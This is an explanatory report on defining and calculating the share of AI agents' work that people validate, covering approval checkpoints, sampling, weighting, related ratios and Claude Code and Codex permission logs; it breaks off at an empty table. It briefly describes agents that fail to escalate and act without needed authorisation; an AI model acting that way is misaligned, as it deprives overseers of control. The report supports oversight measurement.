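# How much of AI agents' work do people check? Definitions, data sources and limits of comparison

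## What counts as human validation of an AI agent's work?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, often many in a row, towards a goal. Agents write and run software, answer customers' emails and change records in company databases. People check only some of that work, and published figures for the share they check are often called the "human-in-the-loop rate".

Validation happens when a person examines a piece of an agent's work and accepts, changes or rejects it. The validation rate is the share of all units of work that people validate. Human involvement is broader and includes anything a person does while an agent works, such as typing an instruction, supplying a password or pressing stop. An agent's work can therefore involve people at every stage without anyone validating it.

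### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the £40 back. The agent looks up the order, reads the shop's returns policy and emails the customer to ask for a photograph. It then stops until the customer sends the picture the next morning. After that, it opens the image, issues the refund through the payment system, updates the order record and emails a confirmation.

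Each of these actions is a tool call, and the kettle case took seven. They fall into two turns. A turn is the stretch of work between an agent's start and its next stop. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ends a turn when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The two turns belong to one session, which is a linked series of turns. The finished output is the £40 and the email that the customer receives.

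These terms are not fully settled. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus even on what an agent is. Jellyfish Research, in *AI Agent Autonomy*, defines a turn as a run of consecutive command-line interactions "bounded by human input". This usually gives the same result as Anthropic's definition, but a refund that needs a supervisor's approval could be an exception. In the toolkit that OpenAI describes in *Guardrails and human review*, a run pauses for approval and later resumes from its saved state without a new user turn, even if the supervisor takes a day to answer. Under Jellyfish's definition, that run might count as two turns.

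### Six forms of check

The shop could have a supervisor approve the refund before the agent issues it. OpenAI gives a similar example of a customer-support agent that can cancel orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the software records a pending request instead of cancelling the order, and the run continues only after an approval or a rejection. A supervisor who reads the complaint, looks at the photograph and clicks "approve" has validated the refund. But OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to give the approval, and its sample code approves every pending request automatically, presumably to keep the example short. A shop that copied this code would log approvals for refunds that nobody had checked.

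Standing permissions cause a similar problem. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which asks the user before it edits a file. That approval lasts for the session, and approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. In the shop, a supervisor who clicks "always allow refunds under £50" has examined at most the current refund. The agent issues later ones on auto-approve, a setting that lets it act without asking for permission each time.

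Review before release comes later in the process. The agent prepares the refund and the email but holds both until an employee has read them. This is also validation, and it can catch problems that approval of a single payment would miss, such as a rude email or a misreading of the returns policy. But the employee may never look at the order lookup or the other steps behind the result, so counting all seven tool calls as checked could overstate how much she reviewed.

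An employee can also go through yesterday's refunds and mark each one right or wrong. This still counts as validation because she examines and judges each refund, but the money has already been paid. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. A single rate that combines checks made before and after payment hides this difference.

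Sampling is a way of choosing what to review, and it can happen before or after release. If the employee examines five of 100 refunds, she has validated five. A low validation rate is compatible with sensible quality control, because a well-drawn sample may give the shop a decent estimate of the error rate across all 100, although checking the sample doesn't correct mistakes in the other 95.

Live monitoring is harder to classify. For example, a supervisor might watch an agent's refunds scroll past, with the ability to halt the agent at any moment. This is human involvement, but it becomes validation only when she examines a particular refund and lets it through or stops it. If she does nothing, the log looks the same whether she examined the refund or missed it.

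Interruptions are also ambiguous as evidence of validation. In a study covering late 2025 to early 2026, Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, its coding agent. Users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and users had received enough help to continue without it in 7%. A correction implies a judgement on the work, but someone who stops the agent because they already have what they need may not have judged it.

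The last form is escalation, in which an agent hands a case to a person instead of finishing it, for example because the photograph is too blurred to show a crack. If the agent passes the case over without a proposal, the employee decides the refund herself and has no agent decision to validate. If the agent proposes a refund and she accepts or refuses it, she has validated the proposal.

Agents also stop for many reasons that have little to do with checking. In a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns from the same study, 11% of Claude's own stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 12% were to request missing credentials or access. Agents may also fail to escalate unusual cases. EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on, particularly if its designers gave it no explicit way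 to hand over.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when the work cannot pass some point until they act, and "on the loop" when the agent carries on unless they step in. The consultancy t2informatik describes people on the loop as supervisors who do not review every decision but can intervene when something looks wrong. By these definitions, the shop's employee is in the loop when she must approve a payment or review work before its release, and on the loop when she monitors the agent live. Reading yesterday's refunds fits neither term well.

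Usage varies a good deal, however. In a paper on military command systems, *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) count users as in the loop if they have complete control to start or stop the automation, and on the loop if they control only its planning. By that standard, a supervisor who can stop the automation may well be in the loop. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, use the phrase for any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making at strategic points, which would cover most of the six checks.

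Everyday usage is looser still. The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* found three meanings among technology companies: people instruct the AI, the AI hands control to a person at key moments, or people review the AI's final work. Only the third is validation by definition. In a demonstration Axios describes, OpenAI's Operator agent handed control back to the user to enter login and payment details, which a user can do without checking anything the agent did.

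Anthropic found even the broad idea of involvement particularly hard to define, because many transcripts contain text from a person who is not steering the agent, such as a message that the agent is moderating. The kettle complaint raises the same difficulty, because a human wrote it but nobody at the shop has worked on the case.

People oversee agents in four main ways: approving actions at checkpoints (in the loop), monitoring agents as they work (on the loop), reviewing work in batches, and using AI to assist with oversight. In batch review, an employee who clears 40 pending refunds in one sitting has made 40 validations if she examined each refund, but far fewer if she glanced at the total and clicked "approve all".

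AI-assisted oversight adds a second AI system, which might screen an agent's refunds and send the doubtful ones to a person. Only the refunds that the person examines count as human-validated. If she reads only the second system's summary, she has checked the summary and not the refunds, and a firm that reports every refund it covers as human-validated is using the term too loosely.

The choice between these modes depends largely on how risky and how reversible an action is. IMDA advises organisations to set approval checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and lists payments as irreversible. The refund is therefore a more obvious place for a checkpoint than the order lookup.

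### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) classify agents by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in order of decreasing user control. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action.

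Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a human or another AI system. In the kettle case, that is arguably the customer, whose approval of his own refund would not protect the shop. In the documentation for Agno, a framework for building agents, the person asking the agent can approve an email, but a refund needs a designated approver who is not the user. Anyone publishing a rate should therefore state whose checks it includes. To fit the scheme to the refund, the table below puts a shop employee in the user's place, who receives the complaints and passes them to the agent.

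| Role | How the refund gets done | What a validation rate would count |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The employee plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps, such as finding the order | Each result or suggestion that she examines and then uses, changes or discards |
| Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the case, and she can edit or take over the agent's share at any time | Her verdicts on the agent's share, including her edits |
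| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, asks for her views and takes requests for changes | The plans and drafts that she examines, but not her answers to questions |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | The refunds that she examines and approves or refuses, but not the passwords she supplies |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and she has only an activity log and an emergency off switch | Nothing before payment, and afterwards only the refunds that she reviews one by one |

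When the employee is an operator, the count leaves out much of the work on the case because she does it herself. When she is a collaborator, it may be hard to say whose work a jointly edited email is. When she is a consultant, her main check may come before the agent issues any refund, because she approves a plan and the agent then carries it out. Counting plans would then give a validation rate of 100%, while counting payments would give 0%.

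As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at the operator level, Google's Gemini Deep Research at the consultant level and the coding agent Devin at the approver level. But a person's role does not determine how much of the agent's work they check. One shop may send every refund to an approver, while another sends only the large ones.

IMDA adapts the scheme into four levels, and its examples show that what a person checks depends on where the firm sets its checkpoints. At the level with the most human control, a person reviews and approves every agent action, so the employee would check all seven tool calls in the kettle case. At the level where human and agent collaborate, the agent needs approval for significant steps such as making a payment, so she would see the £40 refund but not the order lookup. At the level where the agent operates and a human approves, a payment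 needs approval only above a preset amount, so with a £100 threshold the refund would go through without her seeing it. At the observer level, nobody has to approve anything, though someone may audit the work later.

### Who wants the number

A firm's validation rate affects how many staff it needs. A shop with 1,000 refunds a day and three minutes per check needs 50 hours of staff time a day to check them all, or five hours to check one in ten. Escalated cases also take staff time, whether or not they count as validation, so a manager who plans shifts from the validation rate alone will probably hire too few people.

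Regulators focus more narrowly on whether someone with the power to change an outcome is really checking it. The Spanish data protection authority explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that, under EU data protection law, routine sign-off without any influence on the result does not count as human involvement. A checklist from EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist also covers logs, performance indicators and operators' authority to override the system. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. An average rate of checking across all of a shop's tool calls would be of little use for any of this, since many harmless lookups could hide how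 often people check refunds.

Researchers who study autonomy mostly want to know how far people let agents run on their own, and how that changes. Anthropic's follow-up to its first study, for example, analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An interruption or a clarifying question can be as informative about autonomy as an approval, so researchers have good reason to measure human involvement broadly. But anyone who treated such a broad measure as a validation rate would overestimate how much of the work people had examined.

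## How is the rate calculated, and how much does the unit matter?

The validation rate is a simple division:

validation rate = units of work that a person validated ÷ all units of work

To calculate the rate, someone has to decide what counts as a unit, which kinds of check count, how long after the work a check can still count, and whether some units should weigh more because they involve more money or risk. Two people who watch the same agent and the same reviewers can make these choices differently and report very different rates.

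### One month of payments

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. In March the agent completes 1,000 tasks, each ending in one payment, using 10,000 tool calls in total. In 200 of the tasks the payment is large, and a person approves it before the agent sends it. The agent sends the other 800 payments on auto-approve, and in April a reviewer checks 50 of them. The large payments total £900,000 and the small ones £100,000.

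| What the wholesaler counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that a person approved | 200 ÷ 10,000 | 2% |
| Tasks that a person checked before payment | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |
| Tasks that a person checked before or after payment | 250 ÷ 1,000 | 25% |
| Money that a person checked before payment | £900,000 ÷ £1,000,000 | 90% |
| Agents with at least one check | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |
| Firms with at least one check | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

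All of these figures are correct. The rate by tool call is low because the agent makes about ten calls per task and the approver sees one of them. If an update led the agent to make 20 calls per task, the rate would halve to 1%, even though people approved the same payments. Counting tool calls also gives long tasks more weight. Anthropic drew one of the samples for its first autonomy study from individual tool calls, and notes that this overrepresents deployments with many calls in a row, such as repeated file edits.

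Large units need a rule for when they count as checked, because an agent's work for a month consists of thousands of actions. The 100% in the table comes from a lenient rule, under which one check is enough. Under a strict rule, which requires people to check every action, the same agent would score 0%. The 20% for tasks also depends on a lenient rule, because the approver may have looked only at the payment.

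Under the lenient rule, the rate rises with the size of the unit even if people check no more of the work. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of checking each tool call, independently of the others. The chance that a unit of n calls contains at least one check is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18% for a task of ten calls, 87% for a task of 100 and practically 100% for a month of 10,000. So nearly every firm could truthfully report that people check its agents' work, even if they examine only a small fraction of it.

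### Which checks count, and by when

The difference between 20% and 25% comes from the reviewer's 50 later checks, which could not have stopped a payment. The wholesaler can publish both figures, but it has to count tasks rather than checks. If a colleague had already approved 20 of the reviewer's 50 payments, people would have made 250 checks but validated only 230 tasks, and the rate would be 23%.

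The table covers only completed tasks, so it would also omit any payment that the approver refused. If she had refused 50 payments on top of the 200 she approved, people would have validated 250 of the 1,050 tasks that reached the payment stage, or 24%. A firm that looked only at completed tasks would still report 20%.

The time window matters because some checks come late. The wholesaler would report 20% on 31 March and 25% at the end of April. If it counted only checks within seven days of payment, and the reviewer had done ten by then, it would report 21%. A firm that compares its latest month with earlier ones may therefore mistake late checks for a fall in checking. The simplest remedy is to give every task the same number of days to be checked, and to calculate the rate only once the last task has had that long.

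Some of Microsoft's metrics for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, have explicit time windows of this sort. A session counts as abandoned if it ends after 60 minutes of inactivity without a resolution or a handover to a person. A case counts as resolved on first contact if the customer does not need to come back within seven days.

### Weighting by value or risk

All the weighted and unweighted versions of the rate fit one formula:

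rate = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here v is 1 for a unit that a person validated within the time window and 0 for any other unit, and w is the unit's weight. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary rate. If the weight is the amount of the payment, the result is the share of the money that a person checked. For the wholesaler, the share checked before payment is 90%.

Auditors face a similar choice when they decide which transactions to test. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK standard on audit sampling, gives an example with the same proportions, in which 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. Auditors may sample individual units of money instead of items, so larger items are more likely to be selected. But if they test only the large items, they can draw conclusions only about those, and they have to deal with the remaining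 10% of the value separately or judge it immaterial.

For the wholesaler, that approach would show that people checked 100% of the large payments and 6.25% (50 out of 800) of the small ones. Together, these rates are more informative than either 25% or 90% alone, particularly if the firm worries about fraud made up of many small payments.

Weighting by risk is harder, because risk has no natural unit. If the wholesaler gave each large payment a weight of 10 and each small one a weight of 1, its rate before payment would be 2,000 ÷ 2,800, or 71%. With a weight of 5 for large payments, it would be 56%. The payment records don't show which weight is right. Anthropic had Claude score the risk of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, but treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements. An action with a score of 6 is not necessarily three times as risky as one with a score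 of 2, so using the scores as weights would make the result look more precise than it is.

### Approval, edit, rejection, interruption and escalation rates

Firms and researchers also publish several other ratios that readers can easily mistake for the validation rate. Each has its own denominator.

| Ratio | What goes on top | What goes underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Validation rate | Units that a person accepted, changed or rejected after examining them | All units of work |
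| Approval rate | Requests that a person accepted unchanged | Requests that a person decided |
| Edit rate | Requests that a person changed and then let through | Requests that a person decided |
| Rejection rate | Requests that a person refused | Requests that a person decided |
| Interruption rate | Turns in which a person stopped the agent | All turns |
| Escalation rate | Cases that the agent handed to a person | All cases that the agent took on |

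The approval, edit and rejection rates add up to 100%, provided that edits do not also count as approvals. All three exclude work that nobody examined, so a 95% approval rate can occur at almost any level of coverage. Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks at each of two firms. People at the first firm examine 20 tasks and approve 19, while people at the second examine all 1,000 and approve 950. Both firms have a 95% approval rate, but the validation rate is 2% at the first and 100% at the second.

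Published approval rates have the same limitation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and rejected 3%, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. These percentages cover only the prompts and plans that users saw, so they exclude actions that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Because the two rejection rates differ so much, a combined rate would depend heavily on the ratio of prompts to plans.

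Software engineers distinguished review coverage from participation before AI agents became common. Coverage is the share of changes that someone reviews, and participation is how much people take part in the reviews. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) describes a 2014 study of both in three software projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, which found that code with low coverage and participation tended to have more defects after release.

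Even a count of approval requests can depend on a software setting. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose which tool calls pause for a person's input. The person can approve a paused call, edit it, reject it or respond to it. Responding is meant for tools used to ask the user a question, so it supplies information and need not involve judging the agent's work.

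In one of LangChain's examples, an agent makes three calls in one step, to read some data, write a file and run a database command. The read goes ahead at once, and the other two calls wait for a person's decision. By default, the software raises one interrupt that lists both calls, and the person decides on each. In another mode, it raises a separate interrupt for each call. A firm that counted interrupts would record one check in the default mode and two in the other, although the person makes two decisions in both. LangChain plans to make the second mode the default in its next major release, so the firm's count could then rise without anyone checking more.

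Interruption rates depend just as much on the unit. If a user stops an agent once in a session of 20 turns, the rate is 5% by turn and 100% by session. Anthropic counts interruptions by turn but full auto-approve use by session, so nobody can add or subtract the two percentages to find out how much work people oversaw.

Escalation rates vary with what a firm counts as a case. Microsoft defines the rate in Copilot Studio as the share of engaged sessions that the agent handed over to a person, where an engaged session is roughly one that got beyond the greeting. But Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* warns that its customer-service product, Omnichannel, can show a different rate for the same chat. Suppose a customer asks three unrelated questions and the agent hands over the last one. Copilot Studio might record three sessions and one escalation,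 a rate of 33%, while Omnichannel would record one escalated conversation, a rate of 100%.

The two products also calculate resolution rates differently. Copilot Studio divides resolved sessions by engaged sessions, while the Dynamics 365 dashboard that Microsoft documents divides them by all sessions. If 100 customers opened a chat, 80 got beyond the greeting and 60 had their problem resolved, the rate would be 75% in Copilot Studio and 60% in the Dynamics 365 dashboard.

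An escalation rate also doesn't show whether the agent escalated the right cases. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes separate measures for this. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases, of which 100 need a person's authorisation. It escalates 60 of those 100, plus 20 that it could have settled itself. The escalation rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. Escalation precision, the share of escalations in which review changed the outcome or confirmed that approval was necessary, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Escalation recall, the share of cases needing escalation that the agent escalated before acting, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The over-escalation rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The agent acted on 40 cases without the authorisation they needed, which a manager could miss if they knew only that 8% of cases went to a person and about 10% should have.

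### Three ways to count interventions

Researchers also measure human intervention in different ways, and sometimes give different measures the same name. For example, a person and an agent might complete a web task in 20 steps, with the agent taking 16 and the person taking over once, for four steps in a row.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for people and agents working together, defines the "human intervention rate" as the human share of all steps. For this task it would be 4 out of 20, or 20%. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) uses the same name for the share of trials in which a person had to do anything after the initial request, so a single trial with a takeover would score 100%.

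*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. Intervention frequency is the number of takeovers divided by all steps, here 1 out of 20, or 5%. Intervention intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps, here 4 out of 16, or 25%. Intensity exceeds 100% when a person takes more steps than the agent.

The choice also makes a large difference in real data. Guo and colleagues recorded 20 people working with an agent on 400 web tasks. The agent took 2,748 steps and the people took 1,476, so people took 35% of all steps, while the intensity across the whole dataset was 54%. The paper also gives much lower average intensities: 22% for standard tasks and 16% for tasks that participants chose themselves. Those averages are hard to reconcile with the totals, and the paper describes them as percentages of human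 actions, which doesn't match its formula for intensity.

None of these is a validation rate, because people intervene for many reasons. Guo and colleagues found that participants sometimes corrected the agent's mistakes, which implies they had examined its work, but also took over to deal with captchas and awkward menus. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, the rate includes approvals and corrections, but also cases where the user only has to clarify a request, for example by saying which of three clients named John she meant.

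The rates from *HAS-Bench* are also limited because a language model played the human in the main experiments. With human and agent set up as equal partners, the simulated person's share of the steps ranged from 11% to 94%, depending on the agent's model and the type of task. Both extremes came from Claude Sonnet 4, which barely consulted its partner on research tasks but left it nearly all the steps in bargaining. These figures describe how the agents behaved in a test, so they are not evidence of how much work people check.

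### Two metrics called "Agent Autonomy Score"

Two companies publish metrics called "Agent Autonomy Score". Subtracting either score from 100% does not give the share of work that people checked.

VirtusLab's *Agent Autonomy Score* is the percentage of tasks that an agent takes from assignment to merge, when the change becomes part of the software, without human intervention. The score is part of the software company's guide for software teams, last updated in August 2026. Interventions include answering the agent's questions, editing its code, fixing a failed test so the agent can continue, restarting automated tests by hand and revising the task halfway through. VirtusLab suggests that teams aim for at least 70% overall, at least 90% on simple, well-defined tasks and 40% to 60% on complex ones.

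VirtusLab also advises teams not to count planned human checkpoints against the score, so the validation rate can't be worked out from it. Suppose two teams each give their agents 100 tasks, and each team's agents need unplanned help with 30. Both teams score 70%, and subtracting that from 100% gives 30% for each. But the first team has a planned review of every change before it merges, so its validation rate is 100%. The second has no planned reviews, and its 30 interventions were all answers to agents' questions, so its validation rate may be zero.

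Microsoft's "touchless rate" raises a similar difficulty. It is the share of transactions that an agent completes without human intervention. When a transaction is not touchless, a person may only have supplied a missing invoice number.

VirtusLab contrasts its score with what it calls the auto-approve rate, which measures how often a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) merges without human code review. One minus the auto-approve rate would be much closer to a validation rate, with merged pull requests as the unit, but it would still leave out changes that reviewers rejected.

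GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* has even less to do with human checks. GitKraken, which makes tools for software developers, gives each developer a score from 0 to 100 for how heavily they use AI in long sessions with many tool calls. It adds up the tool results from a developer's qualifying sessions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get a figure it calls intensity. The score is then:

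score = min(developer's intensity ÷ organisation's 90th percentile, 1) × 100 × 0.75

The 90th percentile is the level that one in ten of the organisation's active developers exceeds. The 0.75 is a default "maturity factor" that organisations can change. A developer with an intensity of 300, in an organisation whose 90th percentile is 400, would score 56. With the default factor, nobody can score above 75. Because developers are measured against others in their own organisation, a developer's score can fall when colleagues start to use agents more.

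GitKraken is also inconsistent about which sessions qualify. Its overview of these metrics, last updated in June 2026, refers to sessions with at least ten tool calls, but its page on the score also gives the threshold as ten distinct tools. A session in which an agent ran the same command 50 times would meet only the first threshold.

On either reading, the formula doesn't measure whether anyone checked the work. A developer who reads and approves each of an agent's 50 tool calls gets the same score as one who starts the agent on auto-approve and leaves. If both score 75, subtracting the score from 100 would give 25% of the work checked in each case, but the first developer checked every tool call and the second checked none.

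## What do the logs of an agent product record about human checks?

A firm calculating its own validation rate will usually start with telemetry, software's automatic records of what it and its users did. Claude Code and Codex can both log permission decisions with their source, so an analyst can tell whether each came from a person or a setting. But one approval can authorise hundreds of later actions, and a lot of checking happens where the agent's software doesn't record it.

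### One tool call, from request to log entry

Suppose a developer at a hotel chain asks Claude Code to fix a bug that lets guests enter a check-out date earlier than their check-in date. After changing the booking code, the model requests a tool call to run the project's automated tests. Claude Code must then determine whether the call needs anyone's permission.

A hook, which is a check that a firm or user adds to the software, can decide whether a tool call runs. Anthropic provides one kind that runs before the call executes and can block it. If no hook decides, Claude Code looks for a setting that covers the call. Anthropic's monitoring guide lists the possibilities, which include allow and deny rules in the developer's own settings, project settings, company policy, the current permission mode and any permission she gave earlier in the session. Some tools run without a prompt because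 Claude Code classes them as inherently safe. If the developer saved a rule allowing the test command last week, the tests run at once and she sees nothing to approve.

If no setting applies, Claude Code shows her a prompt and waits. She can choose "Yes" to allow this one call, "No" to refuse it, or an option that allows it and saves a rule so that similar calls won't prompt her again. If the call would read or edit a file, she can also give permission for the rest of the session. Or she can dismiss the prompt without answering.

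Claude Code logs a "tool decision" event with the name of the tool, an identifier for the call, the outcome ("accept" or "reject") and the source of the decision. If the call goes ahead, it then logs a "tool result" event with the same identifier. By default, neither event includes the command, so an analyst may see that the developer approved a command without knowing which one.

A firm can also turn on tracing, a beta feature that Anthropic uses to record how long each call waited for a permission decision. A long wait doesn't prove the user read the command carefully, because they may have been away from their desk.

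### Which fields identify a person's decision

The source field is the most useful for calculating a validation rate. The table lists its values for interactive Claude Code sessions, where a person works with the agent directly, and for Codex.

| Product | Source in the log | What happened | Did a person decide on this call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes", or allowed file reads or edits for the rest of the session | Yes |
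| Claude Code | `user_permanent` | The user allowed the call and saved a rule for later ones | Yes |
| Claude Code | `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | Yes |
| Claude Code | `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt without answering | Unclear |
| Claude Code | `config` | A rule, a setting, the permission mode or an earlier permission settled the matter | No |
| Claude Code | `hook` | A hook settled the matter | Usually impossible to tell |
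| Codex | `user` | The user answered an approval request | Yes |
| Codex | `config` | A setting settled the matter | No |
| Codex | `automated_reviewer` | A second AI agent reviewed the request | No |

Anthropic uses the same six Claude Code values in the logs of Cowork, another of its agent products.

The value `hook` doesn't show whether a person was involved. A hook can be a script, a request to another web service or an AI agent, and a firm could build one that messages a manager and waits for her reply. Claude Code also uses the value `config` when the permission prompt fails, for example because the connection closes. Versions before 2.1.216 logged such failures as `user_reject`, so older logs may contain `user_reject` entries where no user refused anything.

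According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's standard setup for a version-controlled folder lets the agent read files, make edits and run commands inside that folder without asking for permission. The agent asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. These requests go to the user by default, but a setting can send eligible ones to a reviewer agent instead.

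Since March 2026, Codex has logged approvals by its reviewer agent separately from approvals by users and settings (gabec-openai, 2026, *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*). A firm with older logs may be unable to tell them apart. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check decides whether actions go ahead. The log presumably labels that check's decisions `config`, as it does a harmless file read, because `config` covers decisions that follow from the permission mode.

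Codex also keeps a running count of approval requests by result. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists five results: approved, approved with amendment, approved for session, denied and abort. Codex therefore separates single approvals from approvals for a whole session, which Claude Code combines under `user_temporary`. But the count doesn't record who answered, and it excludes calls that never needed approval, so on its own it can give an approval rate but not a validation rate. The name "approved with amendment" also doesn't by itself show whether the user amended the command, which would be an edit as defined here, or the rules for later commands.

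A shared standard for recording approvals would help firms that run both agents. Both products export their logs through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists attributes for a tool call's identifier, name, arguments and result, but none for who approved it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the operation of running a tool as still in development. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August. Unless the new repository adds a field for approvals, each firm has to decide for itself which values in one product's log match those in another's.

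### Working out a rate from a short log

The invented log below covers the developer's whole session. The second column is there to help the reader, since a log with default settings would record only the tool's name.

| Call | What the agent wanted to do | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the booking code | accept | `config` |
| 2 | Read the existing tests | accept | `config` |
| 3 | Edit the booking code | accept | `user_temporary` |
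| 4 | Edit the booking code again | accept | `config` |
| 5 | Run the tests | accept | `user_permanent` |
| 6 | Edit the tests | accept | `config` |
| 7 | Run the tests | accept | `config` |
| 8 | Delete the test database | reject | `user_reject` |
| 9 | Install a library for handling dates | accept | `user_temporary` |
| 10 | Run the tests | accept | `config` |
| 11 | Commit the change | accept | `hook` |
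| 12 | Upload the change to the shared repository | reject | `user_abort` |

At call 3, the developer allowed edits for the rest of the session. At call 5, she saved a rule for the test command, and at call 9 she chose a plain "Yes".

To calculate the rate by tool call, the analyst counts the unique call identifiers, which gives 12 calls. Four of these, calls 3, 5, 8 and 9, have the source `user_temporary`, `user_permanent` or `user_reject`, which means the developer approved or refused them. The rate is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, assuming the developer looked at what she was approving or refusing.

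Claude Code logs the dismissed prompt at call 12 as a rejection, but the developer may have dismissed it for a reason unrelated to the agent's work. The 33% figure does not count this rejection. Counting it would give 5 ÷ 12, or 42%.

An analyst who treated every "accept" as a human approval would wrongly report 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. Someone using Claude Code's counter of file edits could easily make this mistake, because Anthropic's guide describes the counter's decision field as the "User decision", although the source of that decision can be `config`. In this log, the counter would show three accepted edits, of which the developer approved one.

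Using only the "tool result" events would cause a different error, because a rejected call produces no result. The log would shrink to ten calls, of which the developer answered three, a rate of 30%. It would omit call 8, where she stopped the agent from deleting a database, which may well have been the most valuable check of the session.

User messages in the logs are not a reliable sign of human involvement. Claude Code logs a "user prompt" event when someone submits an instruction, but also on turns it starts on its own.

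The analyst could also calculate the rate for larger units, because the events include identifiers for the session and the instruction that set off each call.

### When one decision covers many actions

The developer's session permission at call 3 covered the edits at calls 4 and 6. Her saved rule at call 5 covered the test runs at calls 7 and 10. Four calls therefore went ahead because of something she had decided earlier, and there are two ways to count them:

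rate of direct decisions = d ÷ N

rate including covered actions = (d + c) ÷ N

Here d is the number of calls that a person decided individually, c is the number that went ahead under permission the person gave at an earlier prompt, and N is the total number of calls. If d = 4, c = 4 and N = 12, the direct rate is 33% and the rate including covered actions is 67%.

Only the direct rate is a validation rate, because the developer couldn't examine test runs that hadn't happened yet. If the agent runs the tests 500 times over the next month, the broader count rises by 500 and the direct count doesn't change. The broader count is still useful because it shows how much of the agent's work falls within limits the user chose, but a firm should publish it as a measure of authorisation.

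It is also unclear which earlier decisions the broader count should include. Someone installed the hook that allowed call 11, and Anthropic's developers decided that reading a file was safe. If an analyst credited those decisions to people as well, the share would be 11 ÷ 12, or 92%, even though the developer answered four prompts in the session.

An analyst may be unable to work out the broader rate. Claude Code's log records `config` as the source for calls 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 10 without indicating which rule or permission applied. She could guess that call 4 went ahead under the permission from call 3, but `user_temporary` would look the same if the developer had approved only one edit and a project setting had allowed the next. For the test runs, she would need the firm to have turned on detailed logging. A saved rule also carries over to later sessions, whose logs don't show the developer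 creating it.

The way a firm runs the agent can change which of the two counts its log gives. In an interactive session, Claude Code logs `user_temporary` or `user_permanent` only when the user makes the choice. In non-interactive sessions, and in software that firms build with Anthropic's Agent SDK, it logs the same value again for every later call that the choice covers. Calls 4, 6, 7 and 10 would then appear as user decisions, and an analyst following the steps above would report 67% instead of 33%, although the developer did the same checking.

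This matters for many products besides Claude Code. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) analysed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual actions as the agent works. They argue that "always allow" clicks and session-wide permissions keep expanding what an agent may do, because the products have no principled way to narrow it again. If so, the direct rate will tend to fall as a user saves more rules, even if she reviews each new prompt just as carefully.

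### What Anthropic found in Claude Code

The largest published analysis of agent product logs is probably the Claude Code half of Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study. Anthropic could follow whole sessions because Claude Code is its own product. The other half of the study covers agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, where the company sees only isolated tool calls. The Claude Code data run from late 2025 to early 2026.

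| Finding | Unit of count | People and period |
|---|---|---|
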